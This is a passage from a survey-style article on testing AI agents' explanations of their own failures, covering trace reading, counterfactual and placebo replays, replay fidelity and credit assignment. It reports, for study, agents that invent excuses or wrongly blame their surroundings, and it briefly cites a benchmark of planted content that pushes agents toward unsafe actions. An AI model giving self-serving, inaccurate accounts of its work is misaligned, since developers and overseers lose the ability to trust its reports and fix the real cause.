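The deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when an agent had named the right stage. On these figures, hiding the agents' suspicions improves overall accuracy if more than about a quarter of them are wrong. In a second experiment, on software delivery, hiding correct suspicions did not measurably reduce accuracy.

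The simplest precaution is for the reader to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's explanation. Removing the final message is easy, but the agent's earlier reasoning may contain the same excuse, and removing that reasoning can make the reader less accurate. When Xu and Gao took the reasoning out of the ALFAgent runs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 43.7 points. This may be partly because some of the errors were in the reasoning itself, as when the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one.

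### What agreement proves

If a reader who hasn't seen the agent's explanation reaches the same conclusion from the trace, the agent is less likely to have invented its explanation. Agreement proves very little if the reader saw the explanation first. Even independent agreement doesn't show that the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause.

The agent and the reader can also make the same mistake. In the refund case, both may blame the timeout because it is the only visible error. If both are language models, they may have similar biases. Arslan used different models as agents and auditors to reduce this risk, but warns that models from different developers can still err in the same way.

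In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked models whether a coding agent's failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task, such as ambiguous instructions or an unreliable test. Human annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.929), and the best model, which could also run code to investigate, came close to them (0.833). Weaker models blamed the task too often and constructed plausible defences of the agent, so they could easily support an agent that wrongly blames its surroundings.

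The question can mislead both the agent and the reader. In an early version of his experiment, Arslan told the auditor that there was a defect. In episodes with no defect and no alarm from any agent, the auditor accepted this false premise 62.3% of the time for one set of agents and 83.3% for the other. When he changed the instructions to say that there might be no defect, it made no accusations in 7,996 such episodes. Asking "which step caused the failure?" similarly assumes that one step did, and Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest that this is often false.

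Disagreement is also weak evidence. On long runs, even the best readers name the annotated step only about a third of the time, so a reader who contradicts the agent may well be wrong too. Still, the disagreement over the refund points to two things to change in a rerun: the policy at step 4 and the timeout at step 9.

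## Finding the cause by rerunning the task with one thing changed

Some researchers think only a rerun can show whether the old policy or the timeout caused the wrong refund. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should rerun the agent with that thing changed, or use a method validated against such reruns.

One of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own measurements shows how finished runs can mislead. They studied ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which content was planted to make agents act unsafely. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the content had reached the agent in a reply from an outside service. This doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies, because the benchmark's designers had put the content there in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjusting for the type of attack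 and the unsafe behaviour, the two researchers could not tell whether the route made any difference.

Editing a stored trace doesn't show what the agent would have done after the change. If someone replaces the old policy at step 4 with the current one, steps 5 to 14 still show what the agent did after reading the old one. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search for documents, also points out that edited traces can't show whether the agent would have carried an error forward or recovered from it.

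Doubtful labels in the Who&When dataset are another reason to rerun tasks. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the dataset's labels and judged 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In one uncertain case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Annotators have to choose which agent to blame, whereas someone rerunning the task can correct the instruction and see whether the task then succeeds.

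### How a replay works

Canale and Soulis use the following procedure, which is the clearest version of counterfactual replay so far:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context to their state just before step t. They do this by starting again and executing the recorded actions, checking that every tool output matches the original exactly.
2. Replace the agent's action at step t with a different one.
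3. Show the agent the result, and let the same model continue with the same settings until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. Have the checker decide whether the task succeeded.
5. Repeat this k times.
6. Do the same k times with the agent's original action at step t. These are the placebo replays.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

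Here aₜ is the agent's original action, a′ is the replacement, and Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis call the result causal repair and report it in percentage points.

The placebo controls for lucky recoveries and any effect of the restart itself. It has to start at the same step as the changed run, because an agent with more of the task left has more chances to recover. In Canale and Soulis's tests, placebo replays succeeded 19% of the time when they started in the first quarter of a run. They never succeeded when they started at the last step, because repeating the final action only reproduces the original failure.

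The change has to match the explanation. If the agent says it opened the wrong policy, the evaluator replaces that action. If the agent says the order system timed out, the evaluator replaces the tool's error message with the order details. *Causal Agent Replay* supports both changes and also lets a developer edit the agent's earlier history, switch to a different model or have the same model make its decision again.

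The safest approach is to restore the run to a point before the supposed cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about editing only what the agent sees when the mistake also changed the environment. If an evaluator deleted a payment from the agent's history but not from the shop's accounts, the agent would continue in a situation that could not have occurred.

### Rerunning the refund

Suppose a developer runs 20 continuations for each version of the refund. These numbers are invented, and the intervals come from Newcombe's method for comparing two proportions.

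| Change | Correct refunds after the change | Correct refunds in placebo replays | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At step 9, the order lookup works at once | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 points | −15 to 26 points |
| At step 4, the agent opens the current policy | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 70 points | 41 to 84 points |

The first result does not support the agent's explanation. The three correct refunds in 40 continuations split two to one between the groups, which is as evenly as three can split. The second result is very unlikely to be luck. If the policy made no difference, 16 correct refunds would split this heavily in favour of the changed runs about once in 200,000 tries.

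The test found no effect of the timeout, but the interval is wide, so the timeout may still have contributed a little. Any effect is probably smaller than that of the policy. Reliably telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one would take more than 400 continuations of each kind, and few developers would run that many when they have already found a much larger effect to fix.

Five of the 20 continuations failed even with the current policy. Something else must sometimes go wrong after step 4, and neither explanation covers it.

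A low placebo rate can also mean that the agent can't do the task at all. *Before the Fall* checks for this by comparing how often an agent fails from a point partway through a run with how often it fails from the beginning. The tasks are small and involve calendars, refunds, files and inventories. Of 25 natural failures, five were cases where the agent was already likely to fail from the start, so it makes little sense to blame a particular step for them. The earlier steps had made failure more likely in 13 cases, and the other seven were too unstable to classify. In the refund example, the 15 successes show that the agent can do the task when it starts from the right policy.

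### Testing a claim of credit

The same method can test an explanation of success by removing the step that the agent credits. In the version of the example where the refund was correct, the agent credited its search for a newer policy. The evaluator restores that run to just before the search and continues it without the search.

In practice, an agent may search again at the next step. One solution is to let the search run but remove the newer policy from its results. Suppose the agent still pays the right amount in 17 of 20 continuations, compared with 18 of 20 placebo replays. The 5-point difference is well within chance, so the agent probably would have found the policy some other way. If only 3 of the 20 continuations succeeded, the 75-point difference would strongly support the agent's claim.

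Placebo replays, which rerun the task with nothing changed, can also show that a success was partly luck. Canale and Soulis took 65 successful runs and replayed each one five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. In 24 of the 65, the agent failed in at least two of the five replays. If an agent attributed one of those 24 successes to its own good judgement, its explanation would leave out the role of luck.

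In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran an omission test on an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent had read, they deleted only that document from the search results and reran the rest of the search. They compared each new run with the original on answer quality, the quality of the next search and the number of searches needed. A sample of 1,000 questions produced 23,322 comparisons.

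One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. It then used her name to search for her and found the party in another document. If you asked a person which document contained the answer, they would point to the second one, but the agent couldn't have found it without the first.

The researchers call documents like the first one bridge documents. Deleting a bridge document made the run worse, but another model given only the question and that document answered no better than with the question alone. By this definition, 35.7% of the documents were bridges. The opposite case matters more for checking an agent's claims about which documents helped it. Only 770 of the documents helped the other model answer the question, and the agent did just as well or better without 508 of them.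 An agent that credits the document containing the answer could therefore often be wrong.

These figures are less certain than they look because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each rerun with the original run, so any chance difference counts as an effect of the deletion. They used the model's least random setting but acknowledge that this doesn't make it fully predictable. They found almost no correlation (−0.026) between a document's effect on the run and its usefulness to the other model, and concluded that the two are unrelated, but random differences between reruns would also push the correlation towards zero. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the answer, which suggests that many individual differences are noise or that some documents made the answer worse.

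### Why a single success proves little

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to K corrections. If any of them turns the failure into a success, the method marks that step as causally responsible. It does not compare the results with those of unchanged reruns.

Suppose a failed run has a 7% chance of succeeding on any new attempt, whatever anyone changes. The chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is

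1 − (1 − 0.07)⁵ = 0.30

so the rule would mark a completely irrelevant step as responsible about 30% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues used three corrections per step, which lowers the figure to 20%. But they tested every step except the last. In a ten-step run, that makes 27 attempts, and the chance of wrongly marking at least one step rises to 86%.

The 7% is an assumption, and the real rate varies a lot. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. They compared three ways of restarting the whole task, including one with no guidance. The best repaired only 6.90% of the failures, with up to three attempts each. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.4%. Even at that rate, the rule would wrongly mark at least one step in about 48% of ten-step runs.

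Chance recovery can also be much more common. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They had already excluded failures that the agent often recovered from later in the run.

In CausalFlow's tests, the rate was probably low, since the method found no repair for 57.3% of the failed runs. But without a control, nobody can tell how many of the repairs in the other 42.7% worked because of the changed step.

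Adding a control can make the estimated effect of a change much smaller. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) looked at 1,068 failures in mathematical reasoning. Retrying with a diagnosis of the error recovered 18.5% of them, but retrying without using the diagnosis recovered 15.1%, so the diagnosis added only 3.4 percentage points.

The correction may also contain more help than the explanation calls for. Bonagiri and colleagues gave the model that wrote the corrections the right answer to the task and told it not to use the answer directly. When they withheld the answer, the repair rate on a set of difficult web-search questions fell by 21 points, compared with a main result of 21.9%. On programming tasks it rose slightly. Many of the web-search repairs may therefore have worked because the corrections passed on information about the answer. If a correction to step 3 does that, the task can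 succeed even if step 3 contained no error.

Luan and colleagues' replay system, SymTrace, deals with part of this problem. It restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded model and tool outputs up to the chosen step, so the earlier part of the run can't improve by luck. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of the failures, about three times as many as the best restart method, even though restart methods were allowed up to three attempts. This is good evidence that targeted corrections work better than trying again. To show that a particular step caused a particular failure, they would still need to compare the corrected replay with unchanged replays from that step.

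### What the different methods test

The word "causal" means something different in each method based on reruns. In DoVer, a language model reads the log and proposes a hypothesis. DoVer then edits the coordinating agent's plan, or its instructions to another agent, and continues the run from there. Success supports the hypothesis, and DoVer rejects it if the agents carry out the edit faithfully and the task still fails.

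DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of web tasks and 28% on another. On a set of mathematics problems, with different agent software, it recovered 49%. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses. One likely reason the rest remained undecided is that an agent may not follow the edited instruction, or may be unable to, so the rerun never tests the hypothesis. A successful rerun doesn't necessarily show what caused the failure, because a better plan can get around a problem that the original plan didn't cause. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure.

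*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a suspected step, adds a correction there and reruns the agent, then uses the result to revise the original diagnosis instead of stopping at a repair. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT included placebo controls and also tried corrections at the wrong step. Testing the wrong step is useful because a correction that works equally well anywhere in the run provides little evidence about the suspected step. Canale and Soulis say that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including REFLECT, reported a paired placebo at the same step. Both descriptions could be accurate if REFLECT's placebo added a harmless message instead of repeating the agent's original action.

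The basic test in *Causal Agent Replay* is slightly different. The agent makes the decision at one step again, with nothing else changed, and the test measures how often the outcome is then bad. All the later steps also run again, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. The method therefore attributes the bad outcome to the last step where deciding again still makes a clear difference. In the refund case, this test would show how often the agent chooses the right policy on a second try. It wouldn't directly show what happens when the agent always has the right policy, but the same software can test that by forcing the action.

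AgenTracer uses reruns only to produce training data. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), AgenTracer's developers inserted faults into runs and used replay to label the steps responsible, then trained a small model on those labels. The model locates errors by reading a trace, so diagnosing a new failure requires no reruns. This approach would meet Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard if someone first checked the model's diagnoses against reruns on a representative set of failures.

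| Method | What it changes | What happens next | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | An action, replaced with a correct one or a planted fault | Replay produces labels, which train a small model | The step that the trained model blames |
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | The agents continue from the edit | Whether the task now succeeds, and whether that supports or refutes the hypothesis |
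| CausalFlow | One step, with up to three corrections | Later steps run again where possible; otherwise a model predicts the outcome | Whether any correction worked, and the smallest one that did |
| Causal Agent Replay | Usually the agent's decision, which it makes again | The agent continues several times | The change in the rate of bad outcomes, with its uncertainty |
| REFLECT | The suspected step, through an added correction | The agent continues from the recorded conversation | A revised diagnosis |
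| ReplayRCA | One action | The agent continues five times | The success rate minus the placebo rate |

On programming tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues could test CausalFlow's repairs by running the corrected code. On the web-search and medical-search tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. When people checked 30 of the supposed repairs from each of these two benchmarks, they confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of the model's predictions of success. The predictions were fairly accurate, but they are still judgements from reading and don't meet the standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose.

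### ReplayRCA's results

ReplayRCA, which Canale and Soulis released in October 2026, uses replay to compare how well different models diagnose failures. Its test runs come from small models working in the simulated back office with a current and an outdated policy. These agents handled product recalls and damaged stock as well as late deliveries, and the tasks included traps such as customers with the same name and details hidden in images.

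The researchers wanted failures that an agent would repeat, so they kept a failed task only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed each failed run five times from its first irreversible action, without changing anything, and discarded it if more than one replay succeeded. This left 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps and succeeded in 3.5% of their unchanged replays.

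Thirteen models then acted as diagnosers. Each saw the task, the tools and the full trajectory, and was told that the run had failed but not why. It had to choose one step and a replacement action for it. The software deleted or shortened free text in that action, such as the stated reason for a refund, so that the diagnoser couldn't use it to pass advice to the agent.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. Agents succeeded 55.8% of the time after its corrections, and the placebo accounts for the 4.5-point difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest score, 32.3 points, but it rose to 47.4 when the model had more room to reason. These results show that current models can repair many of these failures with one action. Which model is best remains unclear, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after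 correction for the number of comparisons.

Of the 62 failures, there were five that none of the 13 models could repair. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, and a single action can't correct them all. Failures with three or more kinds of error in the final result had an average repair score of only 13.4 points.

One late-delivery case shows how the scoring works. The agent had issued refunds, and the only problem the checker found was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. Nine of the 13 diagnosers chose step 43 and replaced the email. Seven of those replacements scored 80 points, because all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five in the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose step 42 instead and changed the amount of a refund. It scored −60, because all five continuations failed, while three of five placebo replays from that step had succeeded. Without the placebo,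 this correction would have seemed to have no effect, but it probably made success less likely.

Five continuations are also too few to judge a single diagnosis precisely. In this case, the placebo succeeded three times from step 42 and once from step 43, a gap that could easily be chance. Averaging over 62 failures makes the overall scores more reliable, but when the researchers ran one diagnoser a second time, its score on individual failures changed by an average of 21 points. A developer testing one explanation would need more continuations, as in the refund example.

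Scoring by outcomes gives different results from scoring by labels. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favoured, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them. The ranking is uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that the two skills differ. There is clearer evidence that always naming the last step, which can score very well on some labelled benchmarks, is a poor way to repair these runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to act at the final step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, a loss of 17.1 points with an interval of 6 to 28.

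In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and decided, before each irreversible action, whether to replace it, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the outcome of the failing runs by 30.6 points, 14.5 points less than when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between the two tests. GPT-6.1 Sol may have done worse in the second test partly because it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake.

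All these results come from one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model. The results may not carry over to stronger agents. When the researchers tried to collect repeatable failures from a stronger agent, it passed about 92% of the tasks, and none of its failures was stable enough to use.

### From repairing a run to testing an explanation

ReplayRCA scores outside diagnosers, so it doesn't test whether the agents' own explanations were right. It also only partly tests the diagnosers' explanations. Each diagnoser wrote a few sentences about what had gone wrong, but the score depends only on the step and the replacement action, so a model that made the right correction for the wrong reason would get full marks.

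Canale and Soulis state that an effective repair need not be at the root cause. In the invented refund case, correcting the payment amount at step 14 would probably succeed almost every time, more often than opening the current policy at step 4, but it wouldn't show where the wrong amount came from. Effect size measures how much a change helps, so a developer shouldn't use it alone to choose between explanations.

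To test the agent's own explanation, someone would have to record it first and turn it into a specific change, preferably without giving the agent any other help. The test would also have to allow changes to tool outputs. ReplayRCA only lets a diagnoser replace the agent's actions, so it couldn't test the claim that a timeout caused the wrong refund. This gap is significant because when an agent excuses its failure, it often blames something outside its control.

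These tests also take more computation than reading a trace. The two comparisons in the refund example need 80 continuations for a single failure. Canale and Soulis's whole study, including development, took 66,074 calls to language models and 6,258 continuations. A developer could run fewer tests by reading the trace to find a few likely causes and testing only those, along with whatever the agent blamed.

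Some explanations are too vague to test. If the agent had said the refund was wrong because the case was complicated, the developer would first have to ask which complication it meant.

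## When the result of a rerun can be trusted

A clear result from a rerun may not apply to the original run. In the refund example, the changed continuations and the placebo replays both start from a restored copy of the original run. If the copy lacks something, both groups lack it, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the agent being tested is then in a slightly different situation from the one that paid the wrong amount.

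Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want any causal conclusion from a rerun to be backed by a replay certificate, which is a measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed. The evaluator decides beforehand what rate the claim needs. A run's state includes its files and databases, as well as what the running program holds, such as open connections and its place in a sequence of random numbers. They found no measured certificate in the work on DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay or the other replay methods they examined.

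### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp reported a test of their own snapshots. They saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points partway through its tasks. Tools in this environment fail at random, and the researchers tried failure rates of 5% and 20%. A fixed program that used no language model then finished each task in the live run and in the restored copies. The program had the right answers and retried failed calls.

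| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failure rate | States that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after also restoring the random-number position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

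The environment decides whether a tool call fails by taking the next number from a random sequence. The live run was already partway through its sequence, but every copy started again from the beginning, so different calls failed in the copies than in the live run. The saved states were identical byte for byte, and the copies agreed with each other, because they all lacked the live run's position in the sequence. Only comparing the copies with a separate run could reveal the problem.

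The final outcomes never differed in these tests, so the faulty copies were good enough for checking a claim about whether this program would eventually finish the task. But the program finished because it kept retrying, and a language model might give up or try another source after a failed call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a model does.

In the refund case, this flaw could invalidate the test of the agent's explanation. The timeout at step 9 is a tool failure that may occur at random. If it doesn't recur in the placebo replays, the developer will be comparing two sets of runs without a timeout, and will find no effect even if the original timeout mattered. Feeding the recorded error into the placebo replays prevents this.

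### Matching outputs can hide different states

Rebuilding a run by repeating its actions worked at all 24 points, but it isn't always enough. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A run passed if two separate reruns both gave the same printed outputs, database changes and test results as the original. With the random seed set once at the start, 42 runs passed, compared with 68 when Liu and Lu reset the random numbers before every interaction.

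Most of the gap was harmless for the recorded code. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only database changes and test results, the two methods passed 66 and 70 runs. The text differed mainly in login tokens, the strings of characters that prove a user has logged in. In the other four runs, the outputs and test results matched, but the phone app's database held different data.

Another run passed every check under both methods, even though the two reconstructions differed. The agent had logged in 20 times, which produced 20 different tokens in one reconstruction and the same token each time in the other. The researchers then logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one to add an entry to the playlist data. This worked in the reconstruction with 20 tokens but failed in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token. An agent continuing from these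 reconstructions could have got a login error in one but not the other.

A restoration can also fail completely without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld's database files, the software kept using the databases it already had in memory. They noticed only because they had included a check that the restored data matched the saved data.

### Exact replay and agreement in distribution

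Some causal claims require a closer copy of the original run than others. In exact replay, the restored run makes the same moves and gets the same results as the original as long as nothing changes. Agreement in distribution is a weaker standard, under which individual continuations may differ but each outcome occurs about as often as it would have from the original situation.

A developer needs exact replay to find out whether this particular refund would have been right if the timeout had been the only difference and every other random event had stayed the same. Testing the claim that the timeout made a wrong refund much more likely requires only agreement in distribution and enough continuations to estimate the rates of wrong refunds with and without the timeout. Most agents' explanations are best read as claims of this second kind. The repair scores in ReplayRCA also concern rates of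 success, so the continuations don't need to match the original word for word.

The error permitted in a restored copy should be small compared with the effect being measured. In the invented refund test, opening the current policy raised the success rate by 70 points, so a three-point shift caused by imperfect restoration would hardly matter. The same shift could account for most of the timeout's apparent effect of five points. Running more continuations would not help. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift caused by poor restoration.

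Even a perfect certificate, with agreement in all 24 states, leaves some doubt. If the states had been a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could still have been as high as 14%. They were not a random sample, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't claim that their result applies more widely.

### Hosted models, live websites and irreversible actions

Exact replay is often impossible when another company runs the model. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch affects how the computer rounds numbers. *Causal Agent Replay* gives this as one reason a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that makes the model always pick the most likely next word. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

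Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, at temperature 1, and none of the four pairs they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate a rate for hosted models in general.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, reports much larger numbers. She restored coding agents partway through their tasks and let the same model continue at temperature 0. One model's continuations departed from the original actions in more than 90% of cases, and another's in about half. The two models also used different compression methods, so the difference between them may come from the software rather than the models. The environment did not cause the departures, because 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code.

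None of Gonuguntla's 359 unchanged continuations altered the final result. This is limited evidence that rerun results can be trusted, because the original runs solved at most 3% of the tasks, and an agent that nearly always fails will also fail on a slightly different path.

Providers also update their models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes software for recording agent runs, treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. A rerun can reuse the recorded model responses, but only up to the step being changed. After that, the agent needs a live model, and if the provider has withdrawn the original, the rerun tests a different agent.

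Live websites raise the same problem. A developer can save the pages that the agent opened, but after a change the agent may request a page that wasn't saved. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends either a frozen copy of the whole environment or a rule for answering new requests. On web tasks, Luan and colleagues reproduced the recorded failure in 80.78% of attempts with controlled replay, compared with 67.97% when they started again from the beginning.

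Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or paying a real customer. A developer has to rerun these in a copy of the system that sends no real emails or payments, and the copy may behave differently from the real service. *Causal Agent Replay* does not cover real tools with side effects. The experimental mode of the replay software in *NovaFabric* can pass a replacement model response to the rerun, but a replacement tool result changes only the saved record. A developer who used it to remove the timeout would therefore not be testing how the agent behaves without the timeout.

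### Changing what the agent saw

In many explanations, the supposed cause of failure is something the agent read earlier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to test such explanations. All four edit the history the agent sees and leave the restored environment unchanged.

| Change to the history | What it tests | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history: correct an error where it stands | Whether the error in the text affected the agent | Replace the old policy's text with the current policy |
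| Provenance swap: keep the words but attribute them to another source | Whether it mattered who said it | Present the old rate as the customer's claim instead of a company document |
| Placebo history: use harmless text of the same length | Whether the length of the history was the problem | Replace the old policy with an equally long page about opening hours |
| Counterfactual injection: add an error that never occurred | Whether the error can cause this failure | Insert the old policy into a run that used the current one |

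How a model responds to a statement can depend heavily on where the statement seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on mathematics and logic problems. Models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a message from a user or tool than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simple edit of this kind in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Models given a task's instructions over several messages often did worse than when they got everything at once. The researchers chose 237 such conversations and replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." They then replayed the user's recorded messages and let the model write its later replies again. They repeated this method, which they call Turn Surgery, for each earlier reply.

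In 63.7% of the conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the final answer. On tasks with only a right or wrong answer, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation left the score unchanged. In about two-thirds of the conversations that improved, replacing any one of several replies improved the answer, so there was often no single reply to blame.

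Shorter histories probably don't explain the improvement. In a separate test on 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies at once, using either a short acknowledgement or one repeated until it matched the original length. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.069 with the short acknowledgement and 0.068 with the repeated one.

Some conversations may have recovered by chance, as in CausalFlow's tests, because the researchers tried about six edits per conversation and compared each edited conversation with the original, without using unchanged replays as a control. They also reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice each. Only 71.7% gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times, even at temperature 0.

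Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed, although a real user might have replied differently to a different answer. Their results therefore cover only the effect of what the model read. An agent with tools can also change its environment, and editing the history doesn't undo those changes. If the refund agent had copied the old rate into the customer's file, correcting the history would leave that rate in the file, where the agent could read it again.

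The environment can account for a large share of an agent's success or failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix one bug after another in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the evaluator gave them correct versions of the earlier fixes, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

### Two errors that each cause the failure

A perfectly restored run can still mislead a developer who changes only one thing at a time. Suppose the refund agent makes two mistakes. It opens the old policy, which pays $3 per day of delay instead of $4, and it counts three days of delay instead of five. The correct refund is $20.

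| Errors corrected | Amount paid | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9 | Fail |
| Policy only | $12 | Fail |
| Number of days only | $15 | Fail |
| Both | $20 | Pass |

Correcting either error alone doesn't change the checker's result, so replays that correct one error at a time would wrongly rule out both as causes. For the same reason, neither error counts as the decisive step. A benchmark that requires one decisive step for every failure would force an arbitrary choice between them.

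The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, can divide the credit. It imagines correcting the errors in every possible order, notes how much each correction adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. If v(S) is 1 when the run succeeds after correcting the errors in S, and 0 otherwise, the policy error gets:

φ(policy) = ½ [v(policy) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(days)] = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½

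The other error also gets one half, because whichever correction comes second produces the success, and each comes second in one of the two orders. The credits always add up to the total improvement. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses this property to divide an agent's reward among its actions.

The split depends on how the developer measures the outcome. In dollars, correcting the policy adds $3 if it comes first and $5 if it comes second. The average is $4, so the policy error accounts for $4 of the $11 shortfall and the wrong number of days accounts for the other $7.

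A Shapley value also doesn't tell the developer what to fix. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studied simulated payment systems in which messages arrive late or go missing. In one case, a lost message and a reordered one together cost a merchant $28, and each got $14 of the blame. Neither would have caused the loss alone, so fixing either one would have prevented it. The two refund errors also split the credit equally, but the developer has to correct both.

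Searching for the smallest set of corrections that works distinguishes these cases. Sharma planted two faults in each of 70 episodes, either of which was enough to cause the loss. Repairing messages one at a time never identified a cause, while the search and the Shapley value always did. Across all the episodes in which Sharma compared the number of reruns each method needed, the search took an average of 2.3 and the Shapley calculation took 280.1.

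Sharma's agents were ordinary programs that always act the same way, so one rerun was enough to test each combination of corrections. A language model would need many reruns per combination because its actions can vary. Failures with several sufficient causes may be uncommon. In Sharma's simulation, no single repair helped in 5.6% of the episodes with losses from faulty messages, but that figure depends on how the simulator generates faults.

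### The cause and the best place to repair it

The best place to correct a run may be far from the original mistake. *PIVOT* (2026) examined 112 failed travel-planning runs. In 27 of them, a detail in the plan contradicted a tool's output, and in all 27 the wrong detail first appeared when the agent put the final plan together.

A second test kept the first part of a failed run and let a model continue from there, to find the latest point from which the model could still meet the requirement. That point was in the middle of the run in 14 of the 20 cases the test could label, and at the last step in only two. Its exact location is uncertain, because a single continuation came within one step of the majority answer only 63% of the time.

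Some systems separate these questions. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, one model detects an error and another chooses the step to return to. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) requires trace readers to name the step that introduced the error, even if a later check should have caught it.

In the original refund case, a check before the payment at step 14 might be the most useful repair. It could also catch wrong amounts with other causes, including some in the five continuations that failed even with the current policy. An agent that says "I should have checked the amount before paying" may be suggesting a good repair without explaining the failure.

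### When a run cannot be restored

Researchers who rely on traces can reply that many of the most important failures don't meet these conditions. By the time someone investigates last month's refund, the provider may have replaced the model, the shop's database will have changed, and the customer will have the money. The developer can still read the trace, and still has to decide what to fix.

Strict replay checks may also favour simple runs. When Liu and Lu set the seed once, they could reproduce all 41 runs with at most one login, but only one of the 30 runs with more than one. Resetting the random numbers before every interaction raised the second figure to 27, so better restoration solved most of this problem. Liu and Lu did not measure whether excluding runs that could not be reproduced would change conclusions about causes.

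Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept part of this reply, since their standard also allows a method validated against reruns. But the validation can only use runs that someone could restore, and these may differ from the runs where the method is most needed.

Researchers can at least measure how often trace readers are wrong. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system for diagnosing coding agents, found the step annotated as the error in only 19% to 26% of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54% to 57% when it was near the middle. It often chose a later step, where the effects of an early mistake had become visible. Developers should therefore also check the steps before the one the system picks.

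If nobody can rerun a refund, the developer could name the outdated policy as the more likely cause, but should add that nobody has tested what the agent would have done with the current policy.

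## Whether an agent knows why it succeeded or failed

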